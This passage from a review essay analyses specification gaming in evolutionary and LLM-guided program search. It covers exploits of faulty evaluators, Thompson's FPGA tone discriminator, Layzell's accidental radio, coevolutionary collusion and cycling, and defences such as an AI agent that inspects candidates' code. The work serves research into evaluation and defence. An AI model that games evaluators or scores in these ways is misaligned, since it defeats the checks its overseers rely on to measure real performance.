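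How much the size of an exploit's score matters depends on the method of selection. In proportional selection, a candidate's expected number of copies is its share of the population's total score. Selection by rank, which includes tournaments, uses only the order of the scores. Suppose a population has 999 genuine candidates that each score 50, and one exploit:

| Exploit's score | Expected copies, proportional selection | Expected copies, tournaments of five |
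|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1.02 | 5 |
| 100 | 2 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 952 | 5 |

Under proportional selection, an exploit with an enormous score takes over the population in one generation. If scores are capped at 100, the exploit starts with two copies and needs about ten generations to reach half the population. Tournaments select by rank, so an exploit that leads by one point has the same advantage as one that leads by a million. This prevents the instant takeover but doesn't make an extreme exploit any less likely to win. Without mutation, its descendants would still fill almost the whole population within five generations, as in the walking-robot search.

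A ceiling on scores offers limited protection against exploits, because genuine solutions rarely reach it. None of Feldt's 80 published programs was perfect, so an exploit with zero penalty would have beaten them all. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a similar case, in a search for programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard to stay within a fixed memory budget. The evaluator did not check how much memory each program kept, and in two of four early runs the winning program discarded nothing. It scored 95.6, the same as the model with its memory intact. A program that did discard memory would have had trouble matching that practical ceiling.

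Even when a genuine solution can earn a perfect score, the result may depend on whether the search finds it before an exploit that scores just as well. Many searches stop at the first perfect score. If the search continues and the exploit has already filled a population of 1,000, a genuine solution that then appears has no advantage in selection, because the two score the same. Ignoring further mutations, its chance of eventually taking over by luck is one in 1,000.

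### What the defences miss

A range check can reject impossible values, such as infinity, NaN or a negative distance, but whether it catches NaN depends on how the programmer writes it. "Penalise if the force is above the limit" lets NaN through, while "penalise unless the force is at or below the limit" catches it. Neither version catches a number that has rolled over to a plausible value, such as 70,000 stored as 4,464.

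Comparing several outputs catches more errors. An aircraft with the maximum energy in Feldt's specification, 88.1 million joules, can stop within 335 metres only if the average force on it is at least 263 kN, ignoring air resistance, so a reported force of zero contradicts the reported stop. A smaller error could still pass. A check that every program passes is also hard to interpret. For example, none of the 400 programs in Feldt's 1999 study exceeded the cable's limit. Feldt reasonably suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might be enough, but a simulator that understated the force in the cable would have given the same result.

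Treating every crash as a failure stops a candidate from benefiting when its own program crashes. The rule doesn't address overflow, which usually causes no crash, and in the tic-tac-toe tournament the network exploited the rule by crashing its opponents. The organisers could have cancelled any match that ended in a crash, but then a losing player could have escaped defeat by crashing its opponent. Limiting how far away a player could move would have fixed the problem, but the board would no longer have been infinite.

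Validation by a separate program helps only if that program does not use the same faulty data. Oved and colleagues found an exploit in Cloudcast, a task of planning cheap data transfers across a network. The simulator took its prices from the submitted plan instead of the original network, so a plan could appear to cost a fraction of the true amount. Running the plan again reproduced the false price, and only a comparison with the original network exposed it. Removing the exploit lowered the best EvoX result on the task from 1.08 to 1.05, so the higher figure would not have looked suspicious.

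More precise arithmetic has a similar limit. *NeuralCert* (2026) describes a system that searches for mathematical constructions with fast floating-point calculations and then recomputes the results exactly. During development, nearly every defect was a silent disagreement between the two calculations that appeared only on larger or numerically harder problems, so a few small test cases would have missed it. In one version, part of the floating-point calculation had produced only noise, and the exact stage certified the meaningless result. This failure was accidental, but a checker that doesn't validate its input would be just as open to an exploit.

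Another approach is to inspect the candidates' code. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) presents Vesper, a system in which a separate AI agent reads the code of each candidate that passes evaluation. If the agent judges a candidate to be an exploit, Vesper excludes it from the pool of parents so that later candidates cannot inherit the exploit from it. This should work best when the trick is visible in the code, such as when a program contains the expected answers. An overflow in the simulator would be harder to spot, because the only unusual thing in the candidate's code might be a large multiplication.

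Experimenters can also search for faults in the evaluator before the main run. Lehman and colleagues say the braking experiment prompted Feldt's ideas about using evolution to test software. Feldt's 2002 thesis describes a prototype that evolves tests for a program while a developer works on it, and a small case study found faults in both the program and its specification. Feldt warns that many automatically generated tests can create a false sense of security, because the search may have covered only a small part of the possible inputs. A longer or better-guided search for high scores could still reach a fault that the tests missed.

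## Evolved circuits and the objection that only faulty simulators are gamed

Most of the exploits described so far arose in simulations, so one could object that specification gaming happens only because simulators contain errors. On this view, an experimenter who scores every candidate in the real world need not worry about specification gaming, because whatever happens there is physically possible.

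The first premise is too broad, since a tall creature that gets its speed by falling over would do the same on a real floor. A defender could make the narrower claim that a sensible score is safe if it measures the behaviour of real hardware. Experiments with electronic circuits test this claim, because reprogrammable chips let researchers build and measure every candidate.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

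A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip with a grid of small logic cells. Bits in the chip's memory set what each cell does and which neighbours it connects to, so rewriting the bits produces a different circuit. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the first use of evolution directly on such a chip.

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The search could use only a 10 by 10 corner of the chip. Each of the 100 cells took 18 bits to configure, so a candidate was a string of 1,800 bits. No setting of the bits could damage the chip, so the search could try any string.

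Thompson provided neither a clock nor a timing component outside the chip, either of which would have made the task easy. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, so many people thought the task was impossible.

The population was 50. Each generation kept the best circuit unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. Testing a circuit took about five seconds, during which it received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An integrator, which adds up a voltage over time, took a reading i of the output during each burst. The score was:

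fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of i over the five 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of i over the five 10 kHz bursts) |

where k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973.

A circuit scores well if its average output differs greatly between the two tones. Either tone can produce the high output, because the score uses the absolute value of the difference.

The constants correct a flaw in the measurement. A circuit that merely copies its input to its output produces a wave that is high half the time at either frequency, so it should score zero. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. The constants' values imply that it read a copied 1 kHz tone about 0.7 per cent higher than a copied 10 kHz tone. Thompson found that with both constants set to 1, these useless circuits were "an inescapable local optimum".

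The undeserved score was only about a third of one per cent of a perfect circuit's score. But random circuits scored almost nothing, and selection was by rank, so even a tiny lead could let copying circuits take over the population. Most small changes to these circuits would presumably have spoiled the copying before producing any ability to tell the tones apart. Copying was a minor exploit, and it came from a fault in real electronics.

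With the constants in place, the search ran for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 evaluations, and took two to three weeks. The best circuit changed as follows:

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Mostly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz, still a copy for 10 kHz |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz but with rapid glitches |
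| 3,500 | Correct apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct |

### What the circuit depended on

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output, which ruled out about half of the cells and wires. A program then held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did not harm the circuit's performance. Only 32 cells were necessary.

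Some of the 32 cells had no connecting path by which they could affect the output. Holding most of these constant caused only stray pulses or a short delay, but the circuit failed badly when Thompson held the result of one cell's logic function constant. Two working connections passed through this cell, but nothing used that result. Thompson suggested that the cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

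Later tests showed that the unconnected cells all lay on or beside the route of signals whose timing was critical, so these cells probably worked by slightly delaying or speeding up those signals. How the circuit measured time is still uncertain. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, suggest that it used parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of wires and transistors to store a little charge.

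A circuit that relies on such small effects is sensitive to its surroundings. During the run, the chip's temperature stayed within about 5°C of 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop out briefly. At 23.5°C, the output for the 1 kHz tone had brief pulses when it should have stayed at zero.

Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again. The circuit also performed worse on a different chip of the same model.

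### Whether the circuit gamed anything

An engineer would expect a tone discriminator to work on any chip of the right model and in cold weather. Thompson's circuit did neither, despite its nearly perfect score. It also used feedback loops, which the standard rules of digital design forbid to keep circuits predictable. On this view, the circuit gamed a score that measured only its output under one set of conditions, and not the other properties an engineer needs.

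The circuit did, however, perform the task. Thompson had removed the usual design rules to see what a search could do with the physical behaviour of silicon, and he thought it unreasonable to expect the circuit to work at temperatures it had not been exposed to. Its response even to new tones was sensible, with a steady high output above 4.5 kHz and a steady low one below 1.6 kHz.

The case against calling this gaming is stronger. Thompson wanted a circuit that exploited the physics of the chip and told two tones apart, and the search produced one. "Overfitted" describes the circuit better, because its score was accurate for one patch of silicon over a 10°C range and fell when the conditions changed. The copying circuits are better evidence of gaming on real hardware, because they received their small scores without distinguishing the tones.

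### The oscillator that worked as a radio

Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, built a board on which programmable switches could connect electronic components in almost any arrangement. In one experiment, the components were ten transistors and the aim was a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted to do without one.

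Transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate, so preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation had no oscillating circuits to improve. Layzell therefore rewarded the size of the output signal, even if it was just noise. A circuit scored higher as its frequency approached 25 kHz, and lower if the frequency varied between measurements. Layzell anticipated that a circuit might pick up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply, so frequencies up to 60 Hz received no credit.

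Bird and Layzell report that 10 of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target frequency and with an output of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed outputs of only 10 to 50 millivolts and rapid fluctuations in frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, with metal tracks on the circuit board acting as the aerial. The evaluator sampled each circuit for two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to pass for oscillation.

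This was specification gaming even in the laboratory where the circuits evolved. Layzell wanted circuits that generated a signal, but these relayed one that would have disappeared if somebody had switched off the computers. Bird and Layzell do not say how many of the ten unsuccessful runs ended this way. Layzell's reaction, as quoted in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), was "a mixture of respect and humor".

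A simulation of the same ten transistors would not have had this problem, because it would have contained no nearby computers with signals to pick up. Bird and Layzell point out that a simulation includes only the influences its programmer chose to model. They regard this as a drawback, since only a physical system can then develop a sensor nobody planned. For someone who wants an oscillator, it is an advantage, because a real laboratory exposes the candidate circuits to influences the experimenter may never have considered.

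Layzell's other circuits depended on several of these. Some stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, because it had been their electrical path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again once Layzell reloaded them, whether or not the iron was on, but only if the switches were set in the original order. Jason Lohn, who led NASA's research on evolved hardware, told Salon about experiments in which a faulty wire had supplied the power, and repairing it often ruined many of the most promising circuits.

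Most of these circuits were like Thompson's. They did what the experimenters asked as long as the conditions lasted, whereas the radios never did.

### Modern chips

This line of research stalled when Xilinx discontinued the chips Thompson had used and manufacturers stopped publishing what the configuration bits in their chips did. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, revived it on the Lattice iCE40, an inexpensive chip whose configuration format others had reverse-engineered.

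They began by loading one hand-designed oscillator onto four nominally identical chips. It ran at 9.503, 9.912, 9.538 and 9.365 MHz, so the fastest chip was almost 6 per cent faster than the slowest. A conventional digital design tolerates such differences, but a circuit whose timing depends on the exact delays in its cells may fail because of them.

The team then evolved an oscillator that had to produce a set number of pulses per second. A microcontroller counted how often the output rose through 2 volts in one second, and the score was 1/|f − n|, where f was the target and n the count. The winning circuit's output stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, and each rise after a dip counted as a pulse. Whitley and colleagues describe the waveform as upside-down but consider the task complete. That is fair if they wanted only the right number of pulses, but people usually want an oscillator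 to keep a regular beat, and the number of pulses in a second doesn't measure how evenly they are spaced.

The winner also seems to have been lucky. When the team measured it again over time, its frequency missed the target by as much as 100 pulses per second. Under the formula, a miss of one pulse scores 1 and a miss of 100 scores 0.01. The circuit had reached the top of the scale, so it must have come very close to the target during the microcontroller's one-second test. Repeating the test would have exposed this luck, but the irregular waveform could have passed any number of repeats if the counts were right. A longer search makes lucky scores more likely because it tests more candidates.

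The evolved oscillator depended heavily on its original chip. It produced no measurable output on two other chips, and on a third it ran at a different frequency, about 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output failed, but the output recovered when the chip cooled.

### The reality gap and its remedies

Robot researchers often need simulators because tests on real robots take too long. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment in which a Khepera, a small wheeled robot, needed 65 hours to evolve collision avoidance over 100 generations. Batteries also run down, and robots break. Researchers therefore evolve controllers in simulation and transfer them to a robot, where they often perform worse. This drop in performance is called the reality gap. Simulator exploits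 contribute to it, but so do inaccuracies that no candidate has exploited.

Nick Jakobi points out that every simulation leaves some things out and gets others slightly wrong. He uses the term "base set" for the real interactions that a task requires, such as how a sensor responds to a nearby wall. Everything else in the simulation is there only because the program needs some value to run. A controller will transfer to reality if it relies only on the base set and can tolerate small errors in how the simulation models it.

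To force controllers to meet both conditions, the experimenter changes the invented details at random from trial to trial, so any controller that relies on them scores unreliably, and also varies the base set slightly. Random time steps, for example, might have spoiled the gait of the soft robots that vibrated across a simulated floor. Since the details no longer have to be accurate, the simulation can be crude and fast. Jakobi calls this a minimal simulation. Controllers from two such simulations worked reliably in the real world. One set performed a simple memory task on a Khepera robot, and the other steered a robot towards a triangle and away from a square in very noisy conditions.

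Noise also helps in more detailed simulations. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey simulated a Khepera robot using measurements of the real one, and the evolved behaviour carried over to the real robot best when the simulated noise was about as large as the real noise. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* lists adding noise to the sensors and motors as one of three common recommendations, along with basing the simulation on data from a real robot and calibrating it with further tests on the robot.

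Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux took a different approach, which they called transferability. Their search runs mainly in simulation but occasionally tries a candidate on the real robot and records how far its behaviour differs from the simulation. From these few tests, a statistical model estimates the difference for all the other candidates. The search looks for candidates with both a high simulated score and a small estimated difference. A controller that exploits an error in the simulated physics should have a large estimated difference once the robot has tried a similar controller.

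To keep circuits from adapting too closely to one chip, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. The chips could work in parallel, so testing would take no longer. Thompson later built a version with five chips, called the Evolvatron, and continued evolving the population from the original experiment. The circuits became more robust in four out of five cases.

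These methods work against solutions that depend on something the experimenter varies or checks. They help much less when the score is badly chosen. A tall creature falls over in any reasonable simulation, with or without noise, and its real fall would closely match its simulated one, so the transferability method would rate it highly. Using ten chips, as Thompson did, would have exposed Layzell's radios only if some of the chips had been far enough from a computer. Nobody can vary everything, though moving the equipment to another building may remove an influence the experimenter doesn't know about.

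### What remains of the objection

Testing in the real world eliminates errors in simulated physics, which is a substantial benefit when the alternative is a crude simulator.

But an evaluator also has to turn behaviour into a score, and this step can go wrong even on real hardware, where the physics isn't simulated. Thompson's integrator rewarded circuits that copied their input, and Layzell's test rewarded circuits that acted as radios.

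The small number of known exploits on real hardware is also weak evidence that such testing is safe, because the searches were small. Feldt scored 16 million candidates in simulation in five days. Thompson's equipment took five seconds per candidate, so scoring that many would have taken about two and a half years. If larger searches find more exploits, experiments on real hardware would appear safer than simulations even if their evaluators were no better.

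## Coevolution, where opponents supply the score

In most of the searches described so far, the experimenter fixed the scoring rule in advance, and some candidates exploited gaps in it. In coevolution, much of a candidate's score depends on how it does against other evolving candidates. A chess program, for example, earns a point for each opponent it beats, and the opponents evolve as well. The experimenter has to define a win but not good play. The drawback is that the standard changes as the opponents evolve, so the same program can win 90 per cent of its games in one generation and 10 per cent in a later one.

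Danny Hillis had an early success with coevolution when he evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. Cartlidge (2004) recounts in *Rules of Engagement* that ordinary evolution gave Hillis poor networks. Hillis then evolved a second population, made up of test lists that scored well when the networks failed to sort them. The best resulting network needed only one more comparison than the best one known. Harder lists kept replacing those the networks could already sort, so a network could not do well for long by suiting one fixed set of tests.

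### Subjective and objective fitness

A candidate's subjective fitness is its score against its current opponents. Its objective fitness is its quality by a fixed standard outside the competition, such as the share of all possible lists that a network sorts correctly. Coevolution selects on subjective fitness, which may stay flat when both sides improve, when neither improves, or when both get worse. Researchers call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in place.

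In 2001 Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack designed number games in which anyone can see the objective fitness. Noble describes three versions in *Co-evolutionary Design II*. In the simplest, each candidate is a number from 0 to 100 and the higher number wins. In the other two, each candidate has ten numbers and should raise all of them to 10, but a contest compares only one position, which is where the two candidates differ most in one version and where they differ least in the other.

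The least-difference rule can reward candidates for getting worse. Take two numbers instead of ten, and suppose all the current opponents are (8, 8), with a total of 16. The challenger (9, 6) differs from them by 1 in the first position and by 2 in the second. The contest therefore compares the first position, and 9 beats 8. The challenger wins every contest although its total is only 15. If copies of it then become the opponents, the next challenger can win in the same way:

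| New candidate | Current opponents | Deciding comparison | Subjective fitness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) | – | – | – | 16 |
| (9, 6) | (8, 8) | first position, 9 against 8 | 100% | 15 |
| (7, 7) | (9, 6) | second position, 7 against 6 | 100% | 14 |
| (8, 5) | (7, 7) | first position, 8 against 7 | 100% | 13 |
| (6, 6) | (8, 5) | second position, 6 against 5 | 100% | 12 |

Each newcomer gains one point in one position, loses two in the other and wins all its contests. After four replacements, the total has fallen by a quarter. The original (8, 8) would beat (6, 6), but it is no longer in the population. The wins also form a cycle: (9, 6) beats (8, 8), (7, 7) beats (9, 6), and (8, 8) beats (7, 7).

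The search could instead have moved up to (9, 9), which also beats (8, 8). But (9, 9) and (9, 6) both earn a perfect score against those opponents, so selection does not favor the better one. Noble reports that objective fitness can fall in simulations of this game too, and that random drift is not the cause.

### When one side always wins

The simplest number game has no rings, because the higher number always wins, yet coevolution can fail there too. Noble describes runs with two populations of 25. When each candidate faced 15 opponents, both populations reached the maximum. When each faced only one, the populations periodically disengaged, meaning that one side won every contest. All members of a population then have the same score, so selection has no differences to act on, and random mutation gradually undoes earlier gains.

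Facing more opponents helps because it reveals small differences in ability. Suppose the better candidates on the losing side can each beat one opponent in ten. Each has a 10 per cent chance of meeting an opponent it can beat if it plays one contest, and a 79 per cent chance if it plays 15.

John Cartlidge and Seth Bullock studied disengagement in a version of this game where one side could improve more easily. Each candidate was a string of 100 bits, all 0 at the start, and its number was how many of them were ones. Both populations had 25 members, and each member played five opponents. Mutations in the "host" population produced ones and zeros equally often, while 75 per cent of mutations in the "parasite" population produced ones.

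Cartlidge found that in a typical run, the populations came close to the maximum between generations 100 and 150 and then disengaged. They disengaged again from about generation 250 to 500. The parasites drifted back towards 75 ones and the hosts towards 50, the levels that mutation alone would produce. Meanwhile, the parasites had perfect subjective fitness because they still beat every host they met.

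Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy, called reduced virulence, takes its inspiration from natural parasites, which may die out with their hosts if they are too deadly. It gives a parasite the fitness

f = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

where x is the parasite's score divided by the best parasite's score in that generation, and λ is a setting between 0.5 and 1. Fitness peaks at 1 when x equals λ. With λ at 0.75, a parasite that wins three-quarters as often as the best one has a fitness of 1, while the best one has a fitness of 0.89. With λ at 0.5, the best parasite gets nothing. Parasites that sometimes lose therefore leave more offspring, which gives the hosts some opponents they can beat.

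With λ at 0.75 from the start, the two populations stayed engaged for the whole run. The method also worked when 90 per cent of parasite mutations produced ones. Under ordinary selection with that bias, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and never recovered. However, switching to reduced virulence after the populations had disengaged made no difference, because every parasite had the same score and the formula therefore gave them all the same fitness.

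Ordinary selection briefly came close to the maximum before it failed, while reduced virulence held both populations at a steady but lower level. In *Learning lessons from the common cold*, Cartlidge and Bullock also tried the method on sorting networks, and their results suggested that it can help with practical problems.

### Cycling and forgetting

Because subjective fitness measures progress so poorly, researchers need another measure. In the mid-1990s Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller coevolved simulated pursuers and evaders, and devised a test that pits each generation's best candidate against the best opponents from all earlier generations. Nolfi and Floreano report in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* that Cliff and Miller's pursuers usually evolved eyes at the front, and their evaders at the sides or back. But Cliff and Miller described both pursuers and evaders as "rather specially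 adapted" to their opponents' current strategies.

Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano extended the test to the best opponents of every generation, including later ones, and called it the Master Tournament. They applied it to two simulated Khepera robots in a square arena 47 cm wide. The predator had a camera, while the prey could sense only nearby objects but moved up to twice as fast. Each population had 100 members and evolved for 100 generations. Each robot played ten contests against the best opponents of the previous ten generations. A predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 500 time steps, and otherwise the prey scored 1.

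On average over ten runs, Master Tournament scores did not rise at all. The robots were going round a ring of four strategies:

- Prey that stayed still near a wall were easy for a chasing predator to catch.
- Prey that kept moving fast could outrun a chaser.
- Predators that waited for the prey to come close could catch the fast movers.
- Prey that stayed still were safe from a predator that waited.

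In the best run, fast-moving prey appeared at generation 21, disappeared 15 generations later, and evolved again at generations 58 and 98. Neither side needed a new strategy, because an old one was enough to beat the current opponents. Repeating the experiment with real robots produced similar performance and dynamics, although the extra noise eliminated some of the more fragile strategies.

Cycling also involves forgetting. Once all the prey move fast, chasing no longer improves a predator's score, so selection stops preserving the ability to chase. Simione and Nolfi (2019) describe such cycles as the most common outcome of competitive coevolution up to that time. They distinguish between progress against current opponents, past opponents, and opponents the population has never met. Benford and Lehre study forgetting mathematically, looking for the conditions under which a coevolutionary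 algorithm reliably keeps a Nash equilibrium once it has found one. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

### Overspecialisation and stalemate

A candidate can also become too closely fitted to the opponents it meets. This happens in the number game that compares two candidates only at the position where they differ most. A candidate that leads by 3 in one position beats an opponent that leads by 2 in each of the other nine, even though the winner's total is 15 lower. According to Noble, populations in this game raise a few numbers at a time and never produce a candidate that is good at all ten.

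In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) measured overspecialisation in programs that a language model wrote and edited. The programs competed in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to make each other crash. The researchers first ran a separate 1,000-step search against each of 294 human-written programs. These opponents did not evolve, so cycling could not interfere. Together, the evolved programs could beat or tie 96 per cent of the human-written ones, but on average a single evolved program could do so against only 28 per cent.

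Evolution can also stall while both sides still perform poorly. Researchers call this mediocre stability, and it may happen because both sides benefit from not challenging each other, a form of collusion. In 1998 Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack coevolved programs that generated strings of bits alongside two populations that tried to predict the next bit. The generators scored well if the "friendly" predictors succeeded and the "hostile" ones failed. Without the hostile predictors, a generator and a friendly predictor could both have got perfect scores with an endless string of zeros.

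Ficici and Pollack found that small changes to the game determined whether an arms race took place and how it developed. The problem remained in 2025, when *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* described the difficulty as avoiding both one side's collapse and an equilibrium in which neither side innovates.

### Archives, Pareto selection and shared fitness

One remedy for forgetting is to keep old opponents. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a "hall of fame", which saves the best candidate of every generation as an opponent for later ones. Nolfi and Floreano tried this by drawing each robot's ten opponents at random from all previous generations instead of from the last ten. Master Tournament scores then rose steadily in both populations, and sudden changes of strategy became less common.

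However, the Master Tournament favours the hall of fame, because it tests robots against historical opponents, the kind that hall-of-fame robots evolved against. Direct contests between the two sets of robots are more informative. In the original set-up, the hall-of-fame robots tended to do better, but by less than their tournament scores had suggested. Nolfi and Floreano then gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view. Ordinary coevolution now made progress without an archive, and its robots tended to beat the hall-of-fame robots. Results varied widely between runs in both set-ups.

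This may be partly because a growing archive dilutes the influence of current opponents. By generation 100, ten random draws from the archive include the newest champion only about one time in ten, so there is little pressure to counter a new strategy.

Kumar and colleagues found clearer benefits in Core War. In the main part of their study, they evolved a new program each round against the champions of earlier rounds. They ran this 96 times, each time from a different human program, and measured objective fitness by testing the champions on 317 human programs. Champions beat or tied a growing share of these programs over the rounds, whether they had evolved against only the latest champion or a longer history. Extending the history from one champion to ten cut the number of three-program rings by 77 per cent. One evolved program beat or tied about 85 per cent of the human programs.

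An archive provides a standard that changes more slowly than the current population. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) traces cycling, forgetting and disengagement to the lack of a reference that is stable but keeps improving, and proposes a method for supplying one. *The challenge of accurate evaluation* explains that change in the opponents over time does not guarantee overall progress.

Pareto coevolution tackles rings by treating each opponent as a separate objective. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Selection keeps the candidates that no other candidate dominates. Noble illustrates this with four strategies, and the averages here show what a simpler method would use:

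| Strategy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −0.25 |
| C | −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A search that selected on average score could keep A and lose D, the only strategy that beats A. Pareto selection keeps both and drops B, which A dominates, and C, which D dominates.

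Noble and Watson applied the method to Texas Hold'em poker, where the value of a bluff depends heavily on the other players. The method outperformed ordinary coevolution. One of the resulting strategies never bluffed. Before the shared cards appeared, it bet as much as possible with an ace or a pair and folded everything else.

Pareto selection is harder to use with many opponents. Testing every strategy against every other takes too much computation, so a search relies on results from the current generation. Each added opponent also gives a candidate another chance to outscore a rival, which would keep that rival from dominating it. If few candidates dominate others, selection again has little basis for choosing between them.

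With shared fitness, each opponent is worth one point, split equally among the candidates that beat it. If 20 candidates beat the same opponent, each gets 0.05 points, while the only candidate to beat another opponent gets a whole point. This protects unusual abilities that may be useful later.

Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing*, compared shared fitness with reduced virulence in a game where hosts tried to match the parasites' bits and parasites tried to avoid a match. Ordinary coevolution cycled. Shared fitness maintained more variety but tended to settle into a stable mixture of mediocre specialists, an outcome that reduced virulence resisted. Cartlidge's thesis reports that combining reduced virulence with methods that maintain diversity counteracted both mediocre stability and overspecialisation.

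### Whether these failures are specification gaming

A robot that can only wait for fast prey to come near will disappoint someone who wants it to catch any prey. Its high score overstates its ability, as an exploit's score does. But the score correctly records contests that the robot won by catching prey, and it falls when the prey change. Overspecialisation is therefore closer to overfitting than to an exploit, with opponents in place of test cases. In cycling, one overfitted strategy follows another, and each loses its high score when the opponents change.

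Disengagement is more like a stuck search than specification gaming. The parasites' perfect scores overstated their quality as it declined, but no parasite had found a trick, and none gained an advantage over the others from its score.

Collusion fits the definition of gaming much better. If a generator outputs only zeros and a predictor always predicts zero, both score well without learning anything useful. Their scores would stay high with new partners that did the same, just as a loophole in a fixed evaluator stays open when the test cases change.

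Opponents are also part of the evaluator, so their faults can be loopholes. The tic-tac-toe player that won by crashing its opponents exploited such a fault. In Core War, crashing opponents is a genuine solution because it is the object of the game.

Nolfi and Floreano question whether cycling is always a failure. In three of their four set-ups, ordinary evolution could quickly produce a robot that beat any single coevolved champion. They argue that if every strategy has a simple counter, none can beat all opponents, and the best a population can do is switch to whatever works at the moment. This is a good objection, but in their original set-up the hall-of-fame robots tended to do better against both sets of opponents, so ordinary coevolution had missed some general improvement.

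### Longer runs and larger populations

Cycling continues in a longer run, so the strategy the experimenter ends up with depends partly on when the run stops. With a suitable archive, more search can be useful, as it was in the later rounds of Core War. Kumar and colleagues also found that the champions' behaviour changed less from round to round as the archive grew.

Larger populations make disengagement less likely, which Cartlidge attributes to more frequent meetings with varied opponents. Testing each candidate against more opponents also reduces the risk, but some remains even when the population and the number of opponents are both very large. A larger population can hold several strategies from a ring at once, but it cannot remove the ring, because population size does not change which strategies beat which.

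Strengthening the search on only one side can cause more disengagement, which leaves both populations with less to select on. Cartlidge ran the bit-string game 50 times at each of many settings, for 600 generations per run. Disengagement became more common when the parasites had a larger mutation bias, when mutation was more frequent, and when the parasites' selection tournaments were larger than the hosts'.

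Opponents that improve over time can also make the same amount of search more effective. In their last set-up, Nolfi and Floreano used robots with light sensors in an arena full of obstacles. They took the best prey from each of ten coevolutionary runs and tried to evolve predators against it from scratch, with the same population size and number of generations. In eight of the ten attempts, the best predators caught the prey less than 15 per cent of the time. The first predators almost never caught these skilled prey, so nearly all of them scored zero and selection could not begin. The coevolved predators had started against prey as clumsy as themselves, and in nine of the ten runs the best of them caught the best prey at least 25 per cent of the time.

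## What a collection of anecdotes can and cannot show

Lehman and colleagues brought many of the exploits in the preceding sections into the literature in one paper, which gathered stories that practitioners had mostly passed on by word of mouth. A public list that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started in April 2018 includes many of the same cases. Both are good evidence that exploits occur. Whether they also show that exploits are frequent, or become more frequent as searches grow, depends on how the stories were collected.

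### Where the stories came from

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen story became a co-author, which gave people a reason to send in their best one. The paper does not explain how the organisers chose the stories, or describe the 58 they left out.

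Only 11 of the paper's 27 headings concern exploits, with five on badly specified fitness functions and six on bugs. Another eight cover results that exceeded expectations, such as an evolved table that stayed in use for nearly two decades, and the last eight cover parallels with biology. The 11 also include doubtful cases. One heading covers two robot arms that completed their tasks despite a disabled gripper or motor, a result many engineers would welcome.

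Krakovna's list has a stricter rule but covers every kind of AI system. Each entry must be a case of specification gaming, not just surprising behaviour. Krakovna merged several existing lists, and anyone can submit a new case through an online form. The list began with 30 entries, and Krakovna and colleagues reported around 60 in April 2020. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list from April 2024, also has about 60.

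The copy of Krakovna's list credits at least 12 of its entries to Lehman and colleagues, so finding a story in both places does not confirm it. The compilers also disagree about what to count. Krakovna's list includes Thompson's tone discriminator, but Lehman and colleagues present it as a valid solution. The number of entries also does not equal the number of exploits. Sims's creatures take up three entries, while a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the players found four exploits takes up one.

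### What the stories establish

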